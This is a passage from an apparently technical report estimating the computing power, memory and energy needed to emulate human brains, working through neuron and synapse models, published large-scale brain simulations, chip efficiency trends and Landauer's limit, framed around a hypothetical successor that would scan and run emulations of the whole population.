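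By then, the original tissue might be gone. Some electron microscopes shave or burn away each layer after photographing it, so the tissue can't be imaged again. Others image slices collected on tape or silicon, and those slices can sometimes be stained and imaged again. Deleting the images can also be irreversible. A successor that kept only 1 petabyte per person would save almost all the storage space, but it could no longer check the shapes and sizes of structures inside the cells. Zanichelli and colleagues think early archives should keep these details because an emulation might need them.

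The successor could reduce the danger by preserving everyone's tissue first and scanning a few brains at a time. If the first thousand scans lacked something important, it could change the method before scanning anyone else. Waiting would require little more than storing 24 million tonnes of tissue. But a better scanning method would not recover anything lost during fixation, which stops all electrical activity and lets many ions and small molecules wash away. If memories or personality depended on what was lost, the preserved brains would be incomplete too, and the successor would have to discover this while there were still living people.

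## Computing needed for one running emulation

To run an emulation, a computer must calculate how the neurons in a stored brain scan would respond to one another. Estimates of the computing power this takes range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, mainly because they assume different levels of detail. A model that simulates only the electrical pulses between neurons needs far less computing power than one that also simulates the molecules inside them.

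### Estimates from 2008 and 2020

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the full range comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform at most about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations per second. At that speed, the low estimate would require 15 chips and the high estimate 15 quadrillion.

An emulation will probably not have to track every atom. Atom-level simulations usually cover nanoseconds or less, or a few microseconds on the fastest machines, but ion channels can take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is currently unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect atom-level simulations to supply data for simpler models instead.

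*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) examines how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

Carlsmith's mechanistic method adds up the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to match its performance. For example, if 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and each signal takes 1 to 100 operations to process, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the range he finds plausible.

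The functional method starts from the computing needed to do the work of a part of the brain that computers can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does or how completely artificial systems reproduce it.

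The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 W / (3 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If a computer needs at most one operation for each bit the brain erases, about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough. Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed such bounds, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

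The communication method estimates the brain's computing capacity from how much information its parts exchange. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not check the resulting estimates.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 percent. But reproducing a particular person is much harder. A program could do an accountant's job without any accountant's memories. As Carlsmith notes, the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way, whereas an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, which is the harder part of running an emulation.

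### Two models of a brain

Zanichelli and colleagues compare two models, which they call a simplified lower bound and a moderately complex case. The simple one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron has a single changing quantity, its voltage *u*, which incoming current *I* raises and which leaks back towards a resting level:

τ d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*_rest) + *RI*

Here τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away and *R* is the cell's electrical resistance. When *u* reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a pulse called a spike and its voltage resets. Each incoming spike produces a current that rises and fades in a fixed pattern.

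The moderately complex model uses equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of a squid. They calculate the voltage from the currents through separate sodium, potassium and leak channels:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*_Na *m*³*h*(*V* − *E*_Na) − *g*_K *n*⁴(*V* − *E*_K) − *g*_L(*V* − *E*_L)

*C* is the membrane's ability to store charge, each *g* is the strength of one kind of channel, and each *E* is the voltage at which that channel's current stops. *m*, *h* and *n* describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each has its own equation. The model divides every neuron into five connected compartments, so the neuron's branches can have different voltages from its cell body.

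Its synapses also change with use. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, each spike uses up part of a synapse's supply of chemical transmitter, which then recovers. A burst of spikes can therefore weaken a connection for about a second. Neither model includes the longer-lasting changes that form memories.

Such simulations typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second. A brain has 86 billion neurons. A reasonable working figure for its synapses is 170 trillion, close to one estimate of 164 trillion for the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) alone. If the true number were 1,000 trillion, the synapse figures below would be about six times higher.

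A simple neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so all of them together take 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Updating a simple synapse takes about four operations, which gives

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 10⁴ steps/s × 4 operations ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

One Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes between a few hundred and well over a thousand operations per millisecond. At 700 operations for each of five compartments, the neurons take

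8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 5 × 700 operations/ms × 1,000 ms/s ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A Tsodyks-Markram synapse takes about eight operations per step. The detailed model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in total, of which 98 percent goes to the synapses. This total is only twice that of the simple model, even though the detailed neurons take at least 90 times as many operations.

### Updating synapses only when a signal arrives

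Neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times per second at rest, so in nearly all of the 10,000 steps, a synapse's update only calculates how much the synapse has recovered since the last spike. An event-driven simulation skips these updates. When a spike arrives, the simulation uses an exact formula to calculate the synapse's current state from the time since the last spike, then applies the effect of the new one.

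Each such update takes more operations, about 100, but there are far fewer updates. At one spike per second, the detailed synapses take 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 800 times less than before. The Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still need an update at every step because their voltages change continuously, so the total falls only about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Event-driven updating helps the simple model much more. If all the synapses on a neuron respond with the same time course, the computer can add their currents into one running total per neuron. Each spike then takes only about ten operations per synapse to find the target neuron and add the synapse's strength to that neuron's total.

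| Model | When synapses update | Neurons, FLOP/s | Synapses, FLOP/s | Total, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Every step | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Simple | When a spike arrives | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Detailed | Every step | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Detailed | When a spike arrives | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

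Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven updating to save several orders of magnitude even in the detailed model. With the operation counts used here, the saving can't be that large, because the neurons alone take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The saving also shrinks when neurons fire more often or when passing spikes between chips takes time. If neurons fire five times per second and communication triples the effective work for each spike, the detailed model would need 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning rules could add about another 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A reasonable range for the detailed model is therefore 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

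### Why memory determines the number of chips

At their peak speed, 4,500 to 15,000 H100s could perform that many operations. But the computer also has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory, whether or not a spike is arriving. A synapse in the detailed model needs about 16 bytes, four to identify the neuron it acts on and 12 for its strength and current state:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 16 bytes ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes

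or 2.7 petabytes. Rules for learning could double that by adding quantities such as each synapse's calcium level, while storing some numbers less precisely would save part of the increase. The likely total is 3 to 5 petabytes. Even the simple model would need about 1.4 petabytes, at eight bytes per synapse for its target, strength and delay.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3 petabytes would fill nearly 40,000 chips and 5 petabytes more than 60,000. Fitting the data on 10,000 chips would require shrinking it to 0.8 petabytes, for example by deleting about three-quarters of the synapses. Published brain research hasn't yet established whether that would be safe, so 10,000 to 40,000 H100s is a somewhat optimistic range.

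Cheaper, slower storage would not work well, because a single spike can affect thousands of synapses scattered through the computer's memory. Updating every synapse at every step would require reading 27 exabytes per second, which would take 9 million H100 chips at about 3 terabytes per second each. If each neuron spikes once per second, event-driven updating reduces the traffic to about 11 petabytes per second, which would take 3,600 chips at full speed. Scattered data might slow the chips to between 10 and 30 percent of that speed, so the number needed could be 12,000 to 36,000.

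Memory has become a bottleneck because processors have improved much faster. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has 42,400 times the processing speed of Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator but only 540 times the memory. Its 5.4 petabytes of memory and 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would be just about enough for one emulation at this level of detail. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave a similar estimate, that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre, and said this was probably a few decades away.

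Running an emulation at half speed would halve the operations it performs per second, but it would need just as much memory because it would have the same number of synapses to store. The time needed to update the neurons limits how fast it can run. If 20,000 H100s shared the work, each would handle 4.3 million neurons and need about 22 microseconds to update them once. The emulation could therefore run at most four or five times as fast as a biological brain, and less if communication took up much of each step.

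### What researchers have run

Researchers have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, though with a simple neuron model and without any real person's wiring. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; journal version 2024) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses running on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired about seven times per second, and nearly 119 seconds when they fired 30 times per second.

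Scans of living people's brains determined how densely the model's regions were connected, but individual connections were assigned statistically. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the researchers tuned the model to match brain activity measured by functional MRI and reached a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. Functional MRI can't distinguish single neurons, so a good match is only weak evidence that any of them behaves correctly.

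At 16 bytes per synapse, the model would have needed 765 terabytes of memory, but the GPUs had 224 terabytes in total, or 16 gigabytes each. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the model did not store information about individual synapses.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It divided the brain into small blocks, used scans to set the probability of a connection between each pair of blocks, and used random numbers to determine which neurons connected. Because the same starting value always produces the same random numbers, CerebroSim can recreate a neuron's synapses whenever it fires instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact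 index reduced memory use to 21.8 percent of its original level.

An emulation could not use this shortcut. A particular person's connections depend on their genes and experiences, so a computer can't regenerate them from a random number. It has to store each one, which the human-scale simulations avoid. Carlsmith mentions an earlier brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that also avoided this. Izhikevich couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths it needed, so he regenerated the anatomy at every step.

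CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), only about 1 percent of the theoretical peak of the nodes it ran on. Delivering spikes requires a lot of memory access and very little arithmetic. Simulating detailed neurons should use processors more efficiently, since each step takes hundreds of operations on data the chip has already loaded. Even so, running the detailed model in real time takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which would require 40,000 H100s to reach 11 percent of their peak speed, or 10,000 to reach 45 percent.

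LineShine has a better balance of memory and processing for this work than a cluster of H100s. Each node has 576 gigabytes of memory, most of it slower than an H100's, and a peak speed of 120 teraFLOP/s. Five petabytes would fit on fewer than 9,000 nodes. A successor that designed its own hardware could increase the ratio of memory to processing further, so the number of H100s reflects present technology and is not a lower limit.

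Simulations that store individual synapses are still much smaller. Golosio and colleagues ran networks on up to 1,024 GPUs, with about 2.5 billion synapses on each GPU and 2.6 trillion in total. Each GPU had 64 gigabytes of memory, or at most about 25 bytes per synapse, which supports the estimate of 16 to 32 bytes used here. They project that their method could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a European supercomputer.

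The most detailed large simulation covers a mouse's cortex. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Feng and colleagues report that it used 145,728 nodes. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, it calculates ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each neuron. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as this simulation.

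Researchers have run models built from a complete map of real neural connections only for small animals. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of a fruit fly's brain, with 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, running on 12 Loihi 2 chips, which Intel designed for event-driven simulations. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) reports running a model of a fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons, on a single low-cost chip. That model has 25.6 million connections, each representing all the synapses between two neurons.

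| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer | 578 seconds |
| Human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 seconds |
| Part of a macaque's visual cortex, Golosio and colleagues | 4.1 million | 32 GPUs | 15 seconds |
| Fly brain, Wang and colleagues | 140,000 | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.05 to 5.8 seconds |
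| Fly brain and nerve cord, Ye | 166,700 | 1 reprogrammable chip | 0.87 seconds on average |

The range for Loihi 2 is wide because the simulated fly brain's activity varied. When few neurons fired, the chips ran about 18 times faster than real time, which confirms that event-driven hardware can save a lot of computation. But a human brain has about 7 million times as many synapses as Ye's model has connections, and spikes would have to travel between thousands of chips.

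### What could raise the figure

Adding compartments to each neuron would raise the computing requirement most. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a highly detailed neuron could need hundreds. With 500 compartments per neuron instead of the detailed model's five, the neurons alone would take 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 100 times as much. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, but nobody has tested this in a whole brain.

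Learning would mainly require more memory. In one common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. Calculating these changes only when neurons fire would add a small amount of computing, about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. But such simple rules don't capture how synapses respond to bursts of spikes. A more realistic rule would track the calcium level inside every synapse. At eight operations per update and 100 updates per second, that would add 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Updating calcium at every step would add 100 times as much and cancel out most of the saving from event-driven updating.

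A successor meant to keep people living, rather than just responding, would have to include such rules, since an emulation could not form lasting memories without them.

Glial cells, which support neurons and influence their signals, are about as numerous as neurons but act much more slowly. Updating each one ten times per second, at 1,000 operations per update, would take less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If glia affect each synapse separately, the model would also need to store more data for every synapse.

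Neuromodulators are chemicals that change the behaviour of whole groups of neurons, often for minutes or hours. The brain uses hundreds of signalling peptides as well as better-known chemicals such as dopamine. A model that divided the brain into cubes ten micrometres wide and tracked 100 chemicals in each, ten times per second, would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and half a petabyte of memory, assuming ten operations per update. Modelling the chemical reactions inside every cell instead would move the total towards the upper end of the 2008 range.

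Some missing details require hardly any extra computing but are hard to discover. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues built a model of 172,433 simple neurons from the wiring of a female fly and connected it to a simulated body (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). They did not train the model or adjust its settings to improve its behaviour. The simulated fly found 95 percent of the odour sources in nine arenas with obstacles. When they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number and type of connections, it found 18 percent.

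Simple neurons were therefore enough for one useful behaviour. But when Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known functions, only seven met all their criteria. The signal for an escape jump did not reach a muscle neuron because real flies also use an electrical connection there, which the wiring map did not include. Adding it by hand fixed the problem and required almost no extra computing. An odour also activated 68 percent of one group of neurons in the model, compared with 5 to 10 percent in real flies. To correct this, the researchers had to reduce the strength of one class of synapses to 15 percent of its original value. An emulation of a person could need many such corrections, and without good recordings of that person's brain it would be hard to know which ones.

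A brain also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated. The fly's body used fixed rules to turn odours into nerve signals and nerve signals into steps. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether a person would need a copy of their own body, with its particular muscles and hormones, or just any body with normal senses and movement. People keep their memories after losing limbs or gaining artificial hearing, which favours the second view. But hormones affect mood and temperament, so a body without them might noticeably change the person.

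### What could lower it

Since memory determines the number of chips, deleting synapses would save the most hardware. Many synapses are weak, and removing the weakest 50 to 90 percent would reduce the memory needed by a factor of two to ten. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. A weak synapse might contribute little to a person's behaviour today but hold part of a memory they rarely recall, or become important when they learn something new.

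Storing numbers less precisely also saves memory. Ye reduced the data for each fly neuron from 41 bits to 24. The overall activity of the fly's brain stayed almost the same, with a correlation above 0.99, but only 42 percent of individual spikes occurred at exactly the same time. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating differences smaller than the brain's own random variation. By that standard, many of the changed spikes might not matter, provided the errors did not build up over months or years.

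Simpler neuron models could reduce the computing needed from 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to a few times 10¹⁵. The Izhikevich model, for example, can reproduce bursts and other firing patterns with two variables and as few as 10 operations per millisecond, although accurate results can take far more. A later emulation could use detailed neurons only where simple ones gave noticeably different results. Simplifying neurons would save little memory, since most of the data describes synapses.

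Distillation, which in machine learning means training a small network to imitate a larger one, could save more of both. A successor could run the full emulation, record the signals that enter and leave each brain region, and train a smaller network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, the distilled version might need several hundred times less computing than the detailed model. But his estimate doesn't establish that such a small network could also hold one person's memories and habits.

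The result could still count as an emulation, at a coarser level of detail, if the network reproduced the causal steps between brain regions. If the network matched only the person's words and actions, the result would be a simulation, like the chatbot trained on a diary.

Distillation would probably work best over short periods. A few hours of recordings contain many examples of how a person responds from one second to the next, but very few of how their beliefs change or how a friendship develops. To learn those patterns from the emulation, a successor might have to run it for years. At five times normal speed, recording ten years of someone's life would take tens of thousands of chips two years.

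## Running the whole population as emulations

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them, enough to run one detailed emulation, draw 14 megawatts. That is about 140,000 times the power of a human body. For everyone, the total is

8 × 10⁹ people × 1.4 × 10⁷ W ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷ W

or close to two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The world's present energy supply would run only 1.4 million people this way. A successor willing to release 1.2 petawatts of heat on Earth, enough to warm the planet by about 0.6 °C, could run 86 million, about 1 percent of the population. The rest would have to run in space, where a Dyson swarm could power all 8 billion with three parts in ten billion of the Sun's output.

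The 20,000 chips hold 1.6 petabytes, which means deleting about half the synapses. If the successor had to keep every synapse, each person would need about 40,000 chips and 28 megawatts, and the whole population would need more power than Earth receives in sunlight. If each chip weighed 10 kilograms, including its share of the surrounding equipment, 20,000 of them would weigh 200 tonnes, 25 times as much as the lightest habitat for one person.

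### Newer chips and other levels of detail

NVIDIA's newest chip in 2026 is Rubin. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of them, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling, networking and everything else. Each has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so about 5,600 could hold the same emulation as 20,000 H100s. They would draw 14 megawatts, the same as the H100s. This comparison slightly understates Rubin's relative efficiency, because the H100's 700 watts cover only the chip. If an H100 used 1.4 kilowatts with everything included, Rubin would halve the power.

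Four years of progress have helped so little because NVIDIA designs these chips for AI, which mostly multiplies large matrices of low-precision numbers. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* (2026) gives Rubin's headline speed as 50 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit numbers. At the ordinary 32-bit arithmetic that simulated neurons use, Rubin reaches 130 teraFLOP/s, only about twice the H100's speed.

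An emulation that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use far less power. Fifteen H100s at their peak 32-bit speed could run it on about 10 kilowatts. Running 8 billion such emulations would still take more than four times the world's energy supply. If the emulation were a distilled network consisting mostly of matrix multiplications, a single H100 using 16-bit numbers could run it on 700 watts.

Rubin would do even better with 4-bit numbers. It performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second without the shortcut of skipping zeros, which the headline speed includes. An emulation could then use a thirty-fifth of a chip and draw 71 watts, less than a human body. However, that share of the chip has only 8 gigabytes of fast memory, which may be too little to hold a person's memories.

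Simulating more biological detail raises the power needed. *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) scales up from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine detail. The project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts while simulating 10 million neurons. At that rate, the 100 billion neurons Stiefel and Coggan assume in a human brain would need 2.7 gigawatts. But the computer took over eight hours to simulate one second, so running in real time would take about 29,000 times as much power. Stiefel and Coggan give the slowdown as 300,000, which doesn't match eight hours. Emulating one person would then take 78 terawatts, using the 29,000 figure, or four times the world's energy supply.

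| Emulation | Power per person | Total for 8 billion | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain's level of detail, in real time | 78 TW | 6 × 10²³ W | 0.16% |
| Detailed model, 20,000 H100s | 14 MW | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ W | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Detailed model, 5,600 Rubins | 14 MW | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ W | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, H100, 32-bit | 10 kW | 8 × 10¹³ W | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Rubin, 32-bit | 19 kW | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ W | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
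| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Rubin, 4-bit | 71 W | 6 × 10¹¹ W | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Emulating all of humanity at Blue Brain's level of detail would take a noticeable part of a star's energy output. Stiefel and Coggan consider their estimate a lower bound, because the simulation leaves out many processes inside cells. But the energy needed could also be lower, since the simulation ran on conventional processors and a successor would have good reason to find out which details it could drop.

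### Break-even with a living person

An emulation's power is the number of operations it performs per second divided by the number its hardware performs per joule. To match a body's 100 watts, an emulation at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s needs hardware that performs

10¹⁵ FLOP/s / 100 W = 10¹³ operations per joule

and one at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs 10¹⁶. The body's 100 watts are a strict standard, though, because keeping someone alive in an artificial habitat takes at least 6 kilowatts in the low-energy case and 29 in the middle one. Against 6 kilowatts, the break-even points fall to 1.7 × 10¹¹ and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule.

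How soon chips could reach these levels depends on which trend continues. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit performance per watt of NVIDIA's top chips doubled every 1.57 years. Part of that gain came from special circuits for multiplying matrices, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017. Progress since then looks slower. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that a trillion 16-bit operations took 1.28 joules on NVIDIA's best chip of 2020 and 0.44 joules on the B200 of 2024, so efficiency doubled about every 2.6 years. Supercomputers have improved at the same rate. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the efficiency of the leading supercomputer rose from 4.5 billion operations per joule in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023.

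The table starts from the B200's 2.3 × 10¹² operations per joule in 2024 and applies both doubling times.

| Emulation | Compared with | Break-even, operations per joule | Gain needed over the B200 | When the trends reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Body, 100 W | 10¹³ | 4.4-fold | 2027 to 2030 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Low-energy habitat, 6 kW | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | None | Already passed |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Body, 100 W | 10¹⁶ | 4,400-fold | 2043 to 2055, if ever |
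| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Low-energy habitat, 6 kW | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 73-fold | 2034 to 2040 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Middle habitat, 29 kW | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 15-fold | 2030 to 2034 |

These dates are optimistic for a detailed emulation, which can't make much use of matrix circuits. At 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs only about 10¹¹ operations per joule, and Rubin is no better once its cooling and networking are included. An emulation running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s therefore needs a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency to use as little power as a human body. A successor would have to design chips for simulating neurons, because progress in AI chips might help very little.

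Ordinary chips may also stop improving before they get there. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the minimum energy per operation for conventional transistors and the wires between them. Its central estimate for the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The circuitry needed to multiply numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so the ceiling for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. At that ceiling, an emulation running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would draw 3.4 kilowatts, which is less than the low-energy habitat uses but 34 times as much as a body. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, but even at the favorable end of that range the emulation would use more power than a body.

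Fetching data is a separate problem. Ho and his co-authors based their ceiling on the wires inside the arithmetic circuits and put the energy of reading one bit from present memory at about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A detailed emulation whose neurons fire once per second moves about 11 petabytes per second, so memory traffic alone takes

1.1 × 10¹⁶ bytes/s × 8 bits/byte × 5 × 10⁻¹² J/bit ≈ 440,000 W

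Memory traffic alone would use 4,400 times the power of a human body. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per watt doubled only every 3.92 years. At that rate, the power needed for this traffic would take another 24 years to fall to 6 kilowatts and nearly 50 to fall to 100 watts. Placing memory and processors together, as the brain does, would avoid much of this power use.

*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) uses an estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second for the brain, which works out to about 4 × 10¹⁶ per joule, four times the harder break-even point. Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so the accuracy of this figure depends on how their activity is converted into operations.

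### Landauer's limit

Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith used to cap his estimate for the brain, also sets a minimum for the energy an ordinary computer uses. Suppose a computer resets a bit to 0 without keeping any record of whether it was 0 or 1. Two possible states have become one, and the lost distinction has to end up somewhere else, as disorder in the surroundings. The computer therefore releases at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is

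1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

per bit. If an emulation performs 10¹⁸ operations per second and erases 100 bits in each, it needs at least

10¹⁸ × 100 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 0.3 W

All 8 billion people would then need at least 2.3 gigawatts, about the output of two large power stations. This minimum is proportional to the number of bits, assumed here to be 100.

A working computer would need more, because a switch that uses only the minimum energy would constantly flip by accident. Ho and colleagues put the practical minimum for a conventional transistor at between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. With 100 switches per operation, the emulation would draw between 3 and 100 watts, not counting the wires. Reliable switching could therefore eliminate most of the emulation's energy advantage over a living body.

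Landauer's limit falls in proportion to temperature, so a computer at 30 kelvin could erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300 kelvin. On Earth this would save no energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved. In space, the computer could radiate its heat into a much colder sky, but it would need a larger radiator, because the heat radiated per square metre falls with the fourth power of temperature. Running everyone at 300 kelvin would take 2.3 gigawatts and about 5 square kilometres of radiator. At 30 kelvin there would be a tenth as much heat, but the radiator would have to cover 5,000 square kilometres, which is still far smaller than a Dyson swarm.

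Reversible computing would avoid the limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that a computation can do this only if its inputs can be reconstructed from its outputs and its circuits are adiabatic, meaning that they move charge gradually enough to recover most of the energy. An ordinary adder given 3 and 5 outputs only 8, which isn't enough to recover the inputs. A reversible adder keeps the 3 along with the 8, so it can recover the 5 and erases nothing. The leftover numbers accumulate, and the computer has to store them or spend time running steps in reverse to clear them.

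An emulation would still have to erase some information. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that a person's senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second. If the computer erased only that much, the minimum power for one emulation would be less than a trillionth of a watt.

The economist Robin Hanson predicts in *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulations, that emulations on reversible hardware will use much less energy than brains running at the same speed. Stiefel and Coggan think reversible circuits are unlikely to be fast enough. But each adiabatic step loses less energy when it runs more slowly, so a successor could accept slow circuits and use more of them. This would take more matter to save energy, and a Dyson swarm might have plenty of both.

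### Bodies and surroundings

Zanichelli and colleagues note that losing sensory input or movement for long periods impairs brain function, so leaving out the simulated body and surroundings to save computation would probably harm the emulated person. Physics engines such as MuJoCo, which roboticists use to train robots in simulation, already calculate how bodies move and what they touch.

Simulating a whole planet in atomic detail is infeasible, but a much less detailed simulation would look the same to the people inside it. Bostrom suggests leaving out the microscopic structure of Earth's interior and storing distant stars in highly compressed form. Objects near people need continuous simulation, but the computer can fill in microscopic details when someone uses a microscope. Computers inside the simulation are an exception, because their users can check the results. If a simulated person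 runs an H100 at full speed, the successor has to supply the same amount of real computing.

A rough example shows how much these shortcuts save. Suppose the world consists of cubes one centimetre wide, each taking 10,000 operations per second to update. Covering all of Earth's land to a height of ten metres takes

1.5 × 10²¹ cubes × 10⁴ operations/s = 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s

or about 2 × 10¹⁵ per person. Simulating only the 100 cubic metres around each person takes 10¹² FLOP/s, almost 2,000 times less. If five people share a room of that size, the computer has to simulate it only once, and each person's part falls to 2 × 10¹¹. They would still need separate bodies and separate views of the room, which might take 10¹³ FLOP/s each.

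Even the full landscape adds less than 1 percent to the computing needed for a detailed emulation at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which supports Bostrom's view that brains account for most of the computing. But if distillation reduced the brain's requirement to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the full landscape would need twice as much computing as the person living in it, and the shortcuts would become essential.

Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, assuming 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain. If 100 billion people lived for 50 years each, they would have experienced about 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds in total. Simulating that at the same rates would take about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations, ten times his estimate, though he allows for much larger errors. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴²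 operations per second. At that speed, 10³⁷ operations would take a hundred-thousandth of a second.

That planetary computer doesn't exist, but the conclusion is similar for present chips powered by a star. At 14 megawatts per person, emulating all of human history would take 2 × 10²⁷ joules, which the Sun emits in about six seconds.

### Slowing down, taking turns and pausing

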